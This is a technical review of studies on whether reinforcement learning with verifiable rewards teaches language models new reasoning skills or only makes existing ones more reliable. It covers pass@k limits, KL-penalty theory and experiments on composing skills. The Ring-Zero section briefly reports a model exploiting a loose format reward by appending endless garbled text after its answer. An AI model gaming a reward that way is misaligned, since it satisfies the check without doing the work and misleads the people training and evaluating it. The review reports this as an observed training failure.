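*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) states the support claim as a theorem. Any correct answer that has a positive probability after on-policy training also had one before it, so the trained model's pass@k can't exceed the base model's in the limit of infinite $k$.

This tells us little about language models, because they give every finite answer some probability. A language model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, and an exponential is never zero. The theorem therefore shows only that the trained model's support lies within the set of all answers. The result about pass@k is equally uninformative, because a model with any chance of success will eventually succeed, so pass@k approaches 1 for both models as k grows. Wu and colleagues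 acknowledge that the theorem's conditions "rarely hold in practice".

Sampling rules can reduce a token's chance of being drawn to exactly zero. In their tests, for example, Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. But the model still gives the excluded tokens some probability, and training on other answers can raise it enough for the sampler to include them.

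To get a more useful result, Wu and colleagues replace zero with a small threshold $\tau$, such as 1 in 10,000. They then bound the probability that an answer from below the threshold can have after an update. With no added exploration, and with $\beta$ as the strength of the KL penalty, the bound is

$$e^{1/\beta}\left(\tau + \sqrt{2\delta}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the most that the model may already have drifted from the base, measured by KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponential is about 22,000. Even with no drift at all, the bound comes to 2.2, and every probability is below that anyway. The DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1 recipes used weaker penalties, for which the bound is looser still. So at realistic settings this theorem doesn't rule anything out either.

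### What a KL penalty allows

One can work out exactly what RL with a KL penalty would achieve if the optimisation were perfect. For one prompt, the objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

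Solving this for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. With a reward of 1 or 0, a starting success rate $p$ becomes

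$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

In other words, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| Starting success rate | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.027 | 0.996 | above 0.999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0027 | 0.957 | above 0.999 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0000027 | 0.022 | above 0.999 |

A penalty of 1 would keep the model close to its base. At 0.04, the optimal model would almost always solve a problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts. RL can still fail to reach that optimum, not because of the penalty but because the formula assumes the reward of every possible answer is known, while a real trainer has to come across the correct answer first.

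The formula also implies that no problem becomes harder to solve, because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is never below 1. Wu and colleagues prove in a revised version of their paper, now titled *The Invisible Leash?*, that pass@k can't fall for any $k$ under this ideal update. The experiments in the previous section did find lost coverage, so the loss must come from ways in which real training departs from the ideal, such as finite samples and updates for one problem that affect others. Optimising the reward while staying close to the base model doesn't cause it.

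The revised version also changes the subtitle's claim that RLVR "may not escape its origin" to "may or may not". The first version stated as a theorem that any RLVR update lowers the entropy of the model's answers, and the revised version gives a counterexample. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to the right one, multiplying the odds of the right one by nine makes the two equally likely and raises the entropy from 0.325 to 0.693.

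Many runs, such as those in *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026), have no KL penalty. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $\pi^*$ approaches the base model's own mix of correct answers with the wrong ones removed. But with no penalty, a model that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that keeps that mix. Davis and Recht make the same point about their family of objectives, for which any distribution with all its probability on correct answers is optimal. Which of these distributions a run approaches depends on the path training takes.

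### The cost of searching for a rare answer

The sampling claim has better theoretical support than the support claim. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how well a base model covers good answers with a coverage coefficient:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The coefficient is large when the optimal policy often gives an answer that the base model almost never gives. It is roughly the number of samples one has to draw from the base model to get a good answer.

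They study algorithms that can access the model only by sampling from it, and prove that in the worst case these need at least about the smaller of $C$ and $e^{R/\beta}$ samples, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. An algorithm can avoid this only by checking the reward of a sizeable fraction of all possible answers. The proof constructs a problem with a single good answer, unknown to the algorithm, that the base model rarely gives. To find it, the algorithm can either search through the parameter settings, which takes exponentially many samples in the number of parameters, or keep sampling from the base model until the answer appears.

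The bound applies to the number of answers sampled from the model, not the number checked for reward. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that needs relatively few checks however poor the coverage is, because it scores only answers that differ enough from those it has already scored. This helps when checking is expensive, as with human graders, but the model still has to generate the samples. The proof also covers only a simplified class of models, roughly those in which training changes just the last layer.

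*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If the base model gives a correct answer with probability $\alpha$, a version of the policy gradient can make that answer reliable in a number of steps proportional to $1/\alpha$. But reducing the average error below what pretraining achieved can take exponentially many reward checks, because $\alpha$ is tiny for some problems.

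Both papers avoid the barrier by working on individual steps instead of whole answers. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It will write the whole solution once in ten billion attempts on average. If something can check each step, the model needs only about ten attempts per step, or 100 in total. In the setting of *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, with rewards for intermediate steps, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the length of the answer. So part of the barrier comes from rewarding only final answers.

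### Progress on other problems

The calculations so far treat each problem separately and assume that its success rate stays fixed until the first success. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that no way of choosing training problems can get a gradient from a problem that the model never solves. But all problems share the same parameters, so an update from one changes the model's answers to the others.

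The effect can be large when a solution has many steps. With ten steps and a 50% chance of getting each one right, a model solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the chance per step to 80%, the model solves the hard problem about once in nine attempts, even though it was never rewarded for solving it. A group of eight attempts will then usually contain a success.

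*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that this can happen in a simplified model where problems differ in the number of steps they need. When difficulty rises smoothly, progress on shorter problems raises the success rate on slightly longer ones early enough for RL to start improving on those too, and so on up to the longest. When the gaps are too wide, training stalls on long plateaus. There is also some direct evidence from real models. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training only on hard problems steadily raised pass@128 on problems the base model couldn't solve.

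RL amplifies only what the model samples, but it can amplify individual steps, which the model can then combine into a solution it has never written before.

Whether RL finds the right combination of skills depends on the base model. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) analyse a model that already has all the skills it needs and has to learn which one to use at each step, with a reward only for the final answer. They define a task-advantage ratio: the chance of final success if the model uses a given skill at a given step, divided by the chance if it doesn't. Training makes the model use the skill more at that step when the ratio is above 1, and less when it is below 1.

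Suppose a wrong first step in a two-step problem still leads to the right answer 20% of the time, by a shortcut. If the model completes the second step 90% of the time after a correct first step, the ratio of the two success rates is 4.5, and RL reinforces the correct step. If it does so only 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.5, and RL makes the correct step less likely. Barzilai and colleagues prove that when correct steps have a clear enough advantage, the number of training iterations needed grows only with the square of the solution's length. They also prove that with a poor base model, RL can settle on a wrong method even for very simple problems. But their theoretical model assumes that fine-tuning only chooses among fixed skills, an assumption based partly on the results of Yue and colleagues. The proofs are therefore not independent evidence that RL creates no new skills.

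### Learning from failures alone

Because of its baseline, GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group is wrong. But an algorithm that still gives those answers a negative advantage will lower their probability, and since probabilities sum to 1, the total probability of other answers has to rise.

Penalizing wrong answers can make a correct answer more likely even if training never samples it, but this is a slow way to search. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of one in a million and a single wrong answer has a probability of 50%. Removing that wrong answer and redistributing its probability proportionally among the remaining answers only doubles the correct answer's probability, to two in a million. To raise it to one in 1,000 this way, training would have to eliminate answers that made up 99.9% of the original probability.

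In a real network the probability doesn't spread out so evenly. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that penalising wrong answers can also make correct ones less likely, probably because right and wrong solutions to a problem share much of their text. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) tests an algorithm that penalises some answers more than others when every answer in a group is wrong. The algorithm solved more validation problems than the baseline in the first 50 steps, but the two were about level later.

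### Problems that stay unsolved despite successes

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that RL often fails to amplify a correct answer once it turns up, contrary to what the sampling argument suggests. They trained three small models with GRPO, three times each, and followed the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct answer to it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end.

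| Model | No success during training | Learned | Unlearnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.5% | 25.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 31.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.2% | 14.2% | 16.7% |

The percentages don't add up to 100 because the "learned" and "unlearnable" columns count only problems that behaved the same way in all three runs, while the "no success" column counts problems with no success in at least one run. The "no success" column directly shows the sampling barrier, which is large. But about half of the hard problems that did produce successes still didn't improve.

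More successes didn't close the gap between the two kinds of problem. Chen and colleagues replayed earlier correct answers so that every group had exactly one correct and seven wrong, sampled 64 answers per problem, loosened the clipping, and removed the KL penalty, but the gap remained. SFT on correct answers from another model didn't close it either, so the cause isn't simply that RL learns from the model's own samples.

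The paper's preferred explanation is that the model represents these problems badly. The update from a correct answer to an unlearnable problem points in a different direction from the updates for other problems, so learning doesn't carry over. The reasoning behind these correct answers was also often incoherent or wrong, so the reward often reinforced answers that were right by luck. Adding similar problems to the training data didn't fix this, but extensive further training before RL made the updates for hard problems more similar to the rest.

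### How much information a reward carries

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information on average, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the average is about 0.011 bits. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets its reward, which comes to at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord estimates that pretraining offers about 3 bits per token for most of its length. The gap is larger for tasks that take a million tokens.

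This limits how fast RL can teach a model, but more training brings more bits, so it doesn't limit what RL can eventually teach. Ord expects breadth to suffer, but says that RL is good at learning narrow tasks in great depth, citing DeepMind's superhuman Go and Atari programs as examples.

Ord also notes that not all bits are equally useful. A page of web text contains a lot of information that has nothing to do with solving problems. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) makes the same point about SFT and RL. In SFT, the model has to absorb many details of a reference solution that don't affect whether the answer is right. In RL, the reward carries few bits, but they are cleanly separated from the noise.

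### Whether trained models solve only a subset

Taken literally, the subset claim is false. In the revised *Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues compared ProRL-1.5B-v2 with the distilled model it started from on 3,404 questions, allowing up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics question. Both models solved 2,388 questions. The RL-trained model also solved 48 that its starting model hadn't, but it failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Every model in the study lost more questions than it gained, though for some the difference was only a few questions.

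The balance can get worse with more training. In a DAPO run on the same distilled model, the number of olympiad problems gained fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. The source of the answers seems to matter too. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT gained 49 olympiad problems and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61.

All of these counts depend on the number of attempts. A model that fails a problem 8,192 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as about 1 in 2,700, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would have a 25% chance of solving the problem at least once in 800 training samples, so RL could learn from a problem that looks impossible in testing. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, of a kind that ProRL had trained on, the starting model solved none with one attempt, 41% with 1,024 and 90% with 4,096. ProRL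 solved 88% with one attempt. When both models get 1,024 attempts, RL appears to have made more than half of the puzzles newly solvable, but when both get 4,096, it appears to have made only a tenth newly solvable.

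## The evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities

Researchers who think RL can add new abilities mostly accept the measurements by Yue and colleagues but explain them differently. They point out that many of the early runs trained small models for a few hundred steps, on school mathematics that had already appeared many times in the pretraining data. A short run on familiar material is unlikely to add new abilities. Their evidence comes from longer, larger or better-directed training, and from artificial tasks in which the experimenter controls what the model can do at the start.

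Sceptics have two standard replies. One is that the ability was only rare, so the starting model would have shown it given enough attempts. The other is that the model could already do the task and only learned to write its answers in a format the checker accepts or to finish them within the token limit.

### Longer training on more varied tasks

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) made the best-known case for longer training in *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The longest run by Yue and colleagues lasted 450 steps on 2,000 mathematics problems.

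Falling entropy tends to stall long training runs, so Liu and colleagues sampled at a high temperature to keep the answers varied and, as DAPO does, discarded groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, as in the *DeepSeek-R1* recipe.

Accuracy on single attempts rose by about 15 points in mathematics and about 55 points on logic puzzles. Liu and colleagues also report that the trained model could solve some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts they gave it. One was Boxnet, a planning puzzle they had left out of the training data. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, coverage stayed flat or fell. *ProRL* therefore agrees with Yue and colleagues about familiar mathematics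 but disagrees that the same result holds everywhere.

The format reply has some merit here. Liu and colleagues note that the starting model struggled with the answer format of the logic puzzles, and a model that never writes its answer in the required form scores zero however many attempts it gets. The graph-colouring puzzles from the previous section are a better test, because the starting model occasionally solved them. Its scores there fit a success rate of about 1 in 1,900 per attempt, and ProRL's rate was about 1,700 times as high. So the starting model already had the ability but rarely showed it, as we would expect if the first reply is right. But if it had tried one of these puzzles a hundred times, it would usually have failed every time.

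### A trillion-parameter base model

Yue and colleagues allowed that larger models might give a different result. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran RL directly on a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of which are used for each token. They used 16 answers per question and no worked solutions from people or other models. In early training, pass@1,024 rose and then levelled off. Pass@1 kept climbing and reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps. Tang and colleagues call the first phase "discovery" and the second "sharpening".

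The early rise does differ from the results for the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, where coverage barely moved. But it came at the stage when a base model is also learning how to present an answer. The model got one point for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer in marked sections. In trials on a smaller model, Tang and colleagues found that a looser format rule led the model to add endless garbled text after its answer, so they gave credit only to answers that stopped properly. If many of the base model's 1,024 attempts fail in ways like this, coverage can rise without the model learning any new mathematics. A fair baseline would need a checker that ignores format and a token budget large enough for a rambling answer.

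Tang and colleagues describe the early gains as unlocking "dormant" abilities, and don't claim that RL created knowledge. They call the content of pretraining a "rigid upper bound" and say that RL can't invent a proof technique that the pretraining data lack. This is their opinion, since none of their experiments removed a technique from the pretraining data. They do give one small sign of where the model's habits came from. It wrote phrases such as "brain fart" and "wing it" during hard problems, and they attribute these to internet forums in the pretraining data.

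The size of the base model made a large difference. A 104-billion-parameter model from the same family reached only about 71% on AIME 2024, even after 5,200 steps of RL. SFT on answers from the RL-trained trillion-parameter model raised the smaller base model to 86%. So the smaller model could learn much more from the larger model's answers than it had learned from its own RL run. This matches what Yue and colleagues saw with distillation. Here, the teacher had learned to reason through RL on its own answers.

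### A little outside help at the right place

One way around the sampling barrier is to give the model a few solutions to problems it always fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* does this in three rounds. In each round, the current model first attempts every training problem 256 times, to sort the problems by how many attempts it needs. A teacher model then writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solved only after many attempts or not at all. After brief SFT on those solutions, the model trains with GRPO on a mix of difficult problems and ones it can sometimes solve.

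Across five starting models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. They also failed 38 that the starting models had solved. (The total of 538 is probably too high. It includes 86 failures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but that model's pass@256 scores imply about 53.)

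The average gain is large, but it's hard to attribute to RL because the comparison has no model that got the SFT without the RL. The teacher wrote between 60 and 103 solutions for each model over the three rounds. It had to put the final answer in a box, so its solutions could have taught the format as well as the mathematics.

Some of the baseline scores look wrong, too. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256, while DeepSeek reports 86% with one attempt. This gap suggests that the test cut off the model's long answers or failed to parse them. If so, these models could already solve some of the "unsolved" problems, and training may have helped by making their answers shorter or easier to mark.

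### A ceiling on a training run

Some talk of limits on RL concerns something else entirely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how accuracy grows with the amount of computation spent on RL. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the accuracy before RL, $C$ is the computation spent so far, and $A$ is the accuracy that the curve approaches but never passes. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which accuracy is halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 0.25, with $A = 0.61$ and $B = 1$. It reaches 0.43 at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 0.49 with twice as much computation, and 0.58 with ten times as much. Curves fitted to the early part of a run predicted the rest well, including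 for one run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

$A$ measures average accuracy on single attempts, and coverage can be much higher, so $A$ is not the limit set by the base model. $A$ also depends on the training recipe. For a model with 8 billion parameters, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61. The base model was the same in both cases, so a flattening curve doesn't show that RL has reached the base model's limit.

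### Problems chosen to defeat base models

The usual tests leave little room for RL to show a new ability, because many open base models solve nearly all of MATH500 and AIME 2024 if they get 1,024 attempts per problem (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2026). *MATH-Beyond*, the paper that reports this, introduces a test made of problems that common open models of up to 8 billion parameters failed to solve in that many attempts. The problems are ordinary high-school competition mathematics from two collections that researchers use for RL training.

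Two well-known RL-trained models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and the ProRL model, did poorly on this test even at pass@1,024. ProRL's result is a serious problem for the case for longer training, because ProRL was supposed to have expanded what its starting model could do. As the sampling argument predicts, DeepScaleR failed even though its developers had trained it on one of the two collections.

Even a good score on such a test could overstate what training added, because the test consists of problems that the starting model failed in all 1,024 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. It then has a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 new attempts, without any training. To show a new ability, researchers should therefore compare the trained model's results with a second round of sampling from the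 starting model. The same comparison is needed for the 226 problems in the curriculum study, but not for its average gain in pass@256.

*ProRL* and *MATH-Beyond* may both be right. A program can generate graph-colouring puzzles of any size, and what a model learns on small graphs helps it with slightly larger ones. Competition problems that a model has failed a thousand times are unlikely to form a series that gets harder in such small steps. Some may depend on a single idea that practice on easier problems wouldn't necessarily help the model find.

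### Composing functions

Nobody can list all the mathematics that a base model learned in pretraining, so it is hard to say what counts as a new skill. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing the skills. They defined functions that transform strings of letters, and gave them meaningless names so that the model couldn't guess from the names what the functions did. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. Then they removed the definitions from the prompts and ran RL, rewarding only the correct final string.

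Yuan and colleagues used RL to train some models on single functions and others on compositions of two, such as $f(g(x))$. They then tested the models on functions that every model had learned individually but had never composed during RL. Training on single functions hardly helped with longer compositions. Training on compositions of two raised accuracy from near zero to about 30% on compositions of three functions and about 15% on compositions of four, although RL had included neither. When they instead fine-tuned on correct answers to the same two-function problems, accuracy on compositions of three stayed below 3%.

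This result holds up against both replies better than any in the previous sections. All the models wrote their answers in the same format and had the same kind of reward, so a model that had learned only the format would have done equally well after practice on single functions. On the deeper compositions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew with the number of attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues found curves that crossed. Before RL on compositions, the model often ignored the nesting altogether, but afterwards most of its remaining mistakes were within a single function.

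The skill the model learned is still fairly narrow. Llama's pretraining data certainly included code with nested function calls, so the general idea of composition wasn't new to the model. RL taught it to compose, from memory, functions that the experimenters had invented. The skill also transferred to a different task, but only when the model had already learned that task's basic operations.

### Expressions the model never practised

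Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target is 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Every solution has a shape, such as A/B + C, which can be drawn as a tree showing which operations come first. By looking at these shapes, researchers can separate two abilities that other studies often mix, solving longer puzzles and solving puzzles of the same length that need an unfamiliar shape.

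Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers. The trained models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts, and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles. In another run, they removed the shape A/B + C from the training data, along with every four-number shape that extends it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use the missing shapes, first the short one and then the longer ones.

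Large-$k$ sampling can't show whether this is a new ability. Four numbers can form only 7,680 expressions (24 orders of the numbers, 5 ways to place the brackets and 64 choices of operations), so random guessing would eventually solve any of these puzzles. Five numbers can form about 430,000 expressions, and six about 31 million. Although many puzzles have several solutions, a model that usually solves five-number puzzles within 32 attempts is doing much better than guessing.

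Park and colleagues found that the base models could write all the held-out shapes, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with far more sampling than training had used. Training therefore taught the model when to use shapes it could already write. Whether that counts as sharpening or discovery is largely a matter of definition, and Park and colleagues say their findings are compatible with both. The reply that format explains the gains is weak here, since only a tenth of the reward was for format and the held-out shapes use the same answer format as the others.

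Some expression shapes stayed difficult. Among the smallest model's four-number expressions with division as the last operation, 88% were correct when each side of the division had two numbers, 77% when the left side had three and the right had one, and 61% when the left had one and the right had three, as in A/(B − C/D). In this last shape, the model has to commit to dividing A before writing the divisor. A comparison run with SFT learned the shapes in a different order, so the difficulty seems to come from RL and not just from the puzzles.

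### Skills that the model practises separately

The results are much weaker when RL trains two skills separately and the test requires both. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to generate problems from 40 templates, from finding common factors to counting shapes in a rotated polygon. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it on harder problems of the same kind, on problems that combine two of the trained skills, and on problems where the familiar method fails.

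Training often improved accuracy on harder problems of the same kind. On logic-grid puzzles, the model started at about 30%, and training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy by 61 points at those levels and 53 at the next. But in some areas the gains shrank quickly as the problems got harder. On common-factor problems, training on the first two levels raised accuracy on the third from 6% to 10%, and even after training on the first four, accuracy on the fifth was only 3%.

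Combining skills was harder still. Training raised the score on polygon rotation by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but scores on problems that combined two trained skills usually rose by only a few points. Scores did not improve on problems that combined common factors and roots of polynomials. The best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, and Sun and colleagues found that replacing one skill with a neighbouring one removed much of this gain.

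On the problems that need a different method, accuracy usually stayed near zero. The one clear improvement, of 10 points, came from easy variants where the old method still worked. When the task was finding the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy on the ordinary problems by 56 points but lowered it by 30 points, from about 70%, on the problems that need a different method. RL had made the model favor the familiar method so strongly that it used it where it didn't work.

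The model's gains on single skills show that it could learn the answer format, so format doesn't explain these failures. But 1,000 problems from one or two templates is a narrow training set, and training that rewards only one method does nothing to keep the model using others. *OMEGA* is good evidence that new strategies don't appear by themselves after this kind of training, but weaker evidence about a run with tens of thousands of varied problems.

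### Chaining ordinary problems together

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, applied composition to real mathematics problems. Their method joins two existing problems so that the answer to the first determines a number in the second. If the first answer is 7 and the second problem contains a 1, the method labels these numbers X and Y and adds to the combined prompt that Y is 6 less than X. The model has to solve both problems, but the checker grades only the final answer.

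Chaining was meant to make solved problems useful for training again. In an ordinary run with Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 competition problems, the model was soon answering about 75% of them correctly in every attempt, so those problems no longer gave any training signal. Chaining two of them makes a harder problem with almost no extra work.

Xu and colleagues compared ordinary RL with RL on chains of two, and tested both on chains of three, which neither had used in training. The scores are average single-attempt accuracy, in per cent.

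| Base model | After ordinary RL | After RL on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.5 | 78.4 |

Chained training also helped on ordinary tests. Averaged over four mathematics tests and two general ones, it beat ordinary RL by 3.3 points for the smallest model and 10.5 for the largest. Some of this advantage came from having more prompts, since Xu and colleagues could make about 199,000 chains from the original 12,000 problems. With only 12,000 chains, the smallest model's advantage fell from 3.3 points to 2.2.

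Both groups of models had been through RL, so both had learned to format and finish their answers. Two other controls suggest that the gains come from the link between the problems. Placing two problems in one prompt without linking them gave worse results than ordinary RL, and giving the model the first answer gave slightly worse results. The chains-of-three result may partly reflect familiarity with the odd wording of these prompts, but that familiarity can't explain the gains on ordinary tests.

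The rarity reply is harder to dismiss, because single-attempt scores can rise when a model becomes more reliable at each problem in a chain. If a model solves each problem 74% of the time, it solves a chain of three about 40% of the time. Raising the rate per problem to 88.5% raises its success rate on the chain to 69%. That increase equals the whole gain of the 4-billion-parameter model and requires no new skill. *Composition-RL* therefore shows that chained problems are better training material, but leaves open whether the model can now do something that it couldn't do before.

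### Why the results on combining skills differ

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report results that seem to contradict those of Yuan and colleagues. They used arithmetic on 11 symbols whose meanings change from problem to problem, so a model can't rely on ordinary arithmetic facts. Some problems ask for the result of a series of steps, and others give the result and ask for the starting value. Both kinds can be solved by working forwards from the beginning, which suits the first kind, or backwards from the end, which suits the second.

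They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on solutions of two to five steps that used only the forward method, only the backward method or a random mix. They then trained it with RL, either on problems of the same length or on longer ones with six to nine steps. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on the longer problems, in per cent.

| Training | Backward method only | Forward method only | Both methods |
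|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.5 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| SFT, then RL on short problems | 18.4 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| SFT, then RL on long problems | 50.8 | 58.3 | 95.7 |

When the model already had both methods, it quickly learned through RL to pick the right one for each problem, and then became better at carrying them out. A model that started with only one method never found the other. The forward-only model stayed at about 11% accuracy on long problems where the answer is the starting value, close to the 9% expected from guessing among 11 symbols. Many of its rewards on those problems must therefore have come from lucky guesses, which don't help it find a better method.

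Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested composition by chaining several such problems together. If the fine-tuning data included chains of two, RL on chains of three to five improved results greatly. If the data had no chains, the same RL produced no improvement, although the model could solve each part. They say this is in tension with the finding that RL can teach composition when the model knows only the separate skills. Their KL penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.05, is unlikely to explain the failure, because by the formula in the previous section it would still let RL multiply the odds of a correct answer by nearly 500 million.

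A more likely reason is the difficulty of the first RL tasks. Yuan and colleagues started RL on compositions of two, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight to chains of three to five. Suppose a model can solve each part separately but passes a result correctly from one part to the next only 5% of the time. It solves 5% of chains of two, so about a third of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. On chains of three its success rate is 0.25%, and only one group in 50 will contain a success. On chains of five it succeeds about six times in a million. RL therefore has enough successes to learn from on chains of two, but almost none on chains of five. A few examples of short chains in the fine-tuning data would help in the same way as an easier first stage of RL.

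The weak results in *OMEGA* probably have another cause, which He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied directly in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained one model on single operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. They trained another, for the same number of steps, on sequences in which each operation acts on the result of the last. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The pattern held for three model families and became stronger when the sequences mixed different operations.

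He and colleagues explain this partly by accumulating errors, since one early mistake spoils everything after it. Training on single operations also always starts from a correct list in the prompt. In a sequence, the model has to work from a list it wrote itself after the first operation, which it was never trained to do.

*OMEGA* trained the skills separately and found little transfer, while Yuan and colleagues and *Composition-RL* trained on combinations and found considerable transfer. The Countdown results are consistent with this, because every Countdown puzzle already combines operations. On this evidence, RL can extend a model's way of combining skills beyond anything the model practised, if training includes some combinations and the model gets a few of them right early on. None of these experiments shows RL producing a method that was entirely absent from the starting model.

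### Frontier systems

By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Any limit set by the base model therefore need not be low. If RL only made these systems more reliable at what their base models could already do, then those base models could already, on rare occasions, produce mathematics that no person had managed. But the results don't show which stage of training supplied the ability. The systems differ from the small models in this section in their pretraining, fine-tuning data and RL, and often in the tools and time they have for each problem. To separate these factors, someone would have to give the matching base model the same problems, tools and token budget, and enough attempts to see whether it ever finds a proof. If a proof appeared only once in a billion attempts, even the developer couldn't afford that test.

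## What repeated-sampling scores do and do not show

Both sides of the debate rely on pass@k at large $k$, but they disagree about what it measures. A model passes a problem if a checker marks at least one of its $k$ answers right, so the score depends partly on how easy the answers are to guess, how long the model may write and how the prompt is worded. Yue and colleagues treat the score as the boundary of what a model can do, so when the base model scores higher at large $k$, they conclude that RL has narrowed the model's abilities. But RL may lower the score while teaching the model something new.

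### Lucky guesses

Most math checkers compare only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A language model can do better, since even flawed reasoning often narrows the possibilities. If RL makes a model guess less, its pass@k can fall without any loss of ability.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proposes a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The measure is calculated like pass@k, except that an attempt counts only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

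Suppose a model gets the right answer in 6 of 1,024 attempts, but the reasoning is sound in only one of those 6. Its pass@128 on that problem is 0.55, and its CoT-Pass@128 is 0.125.

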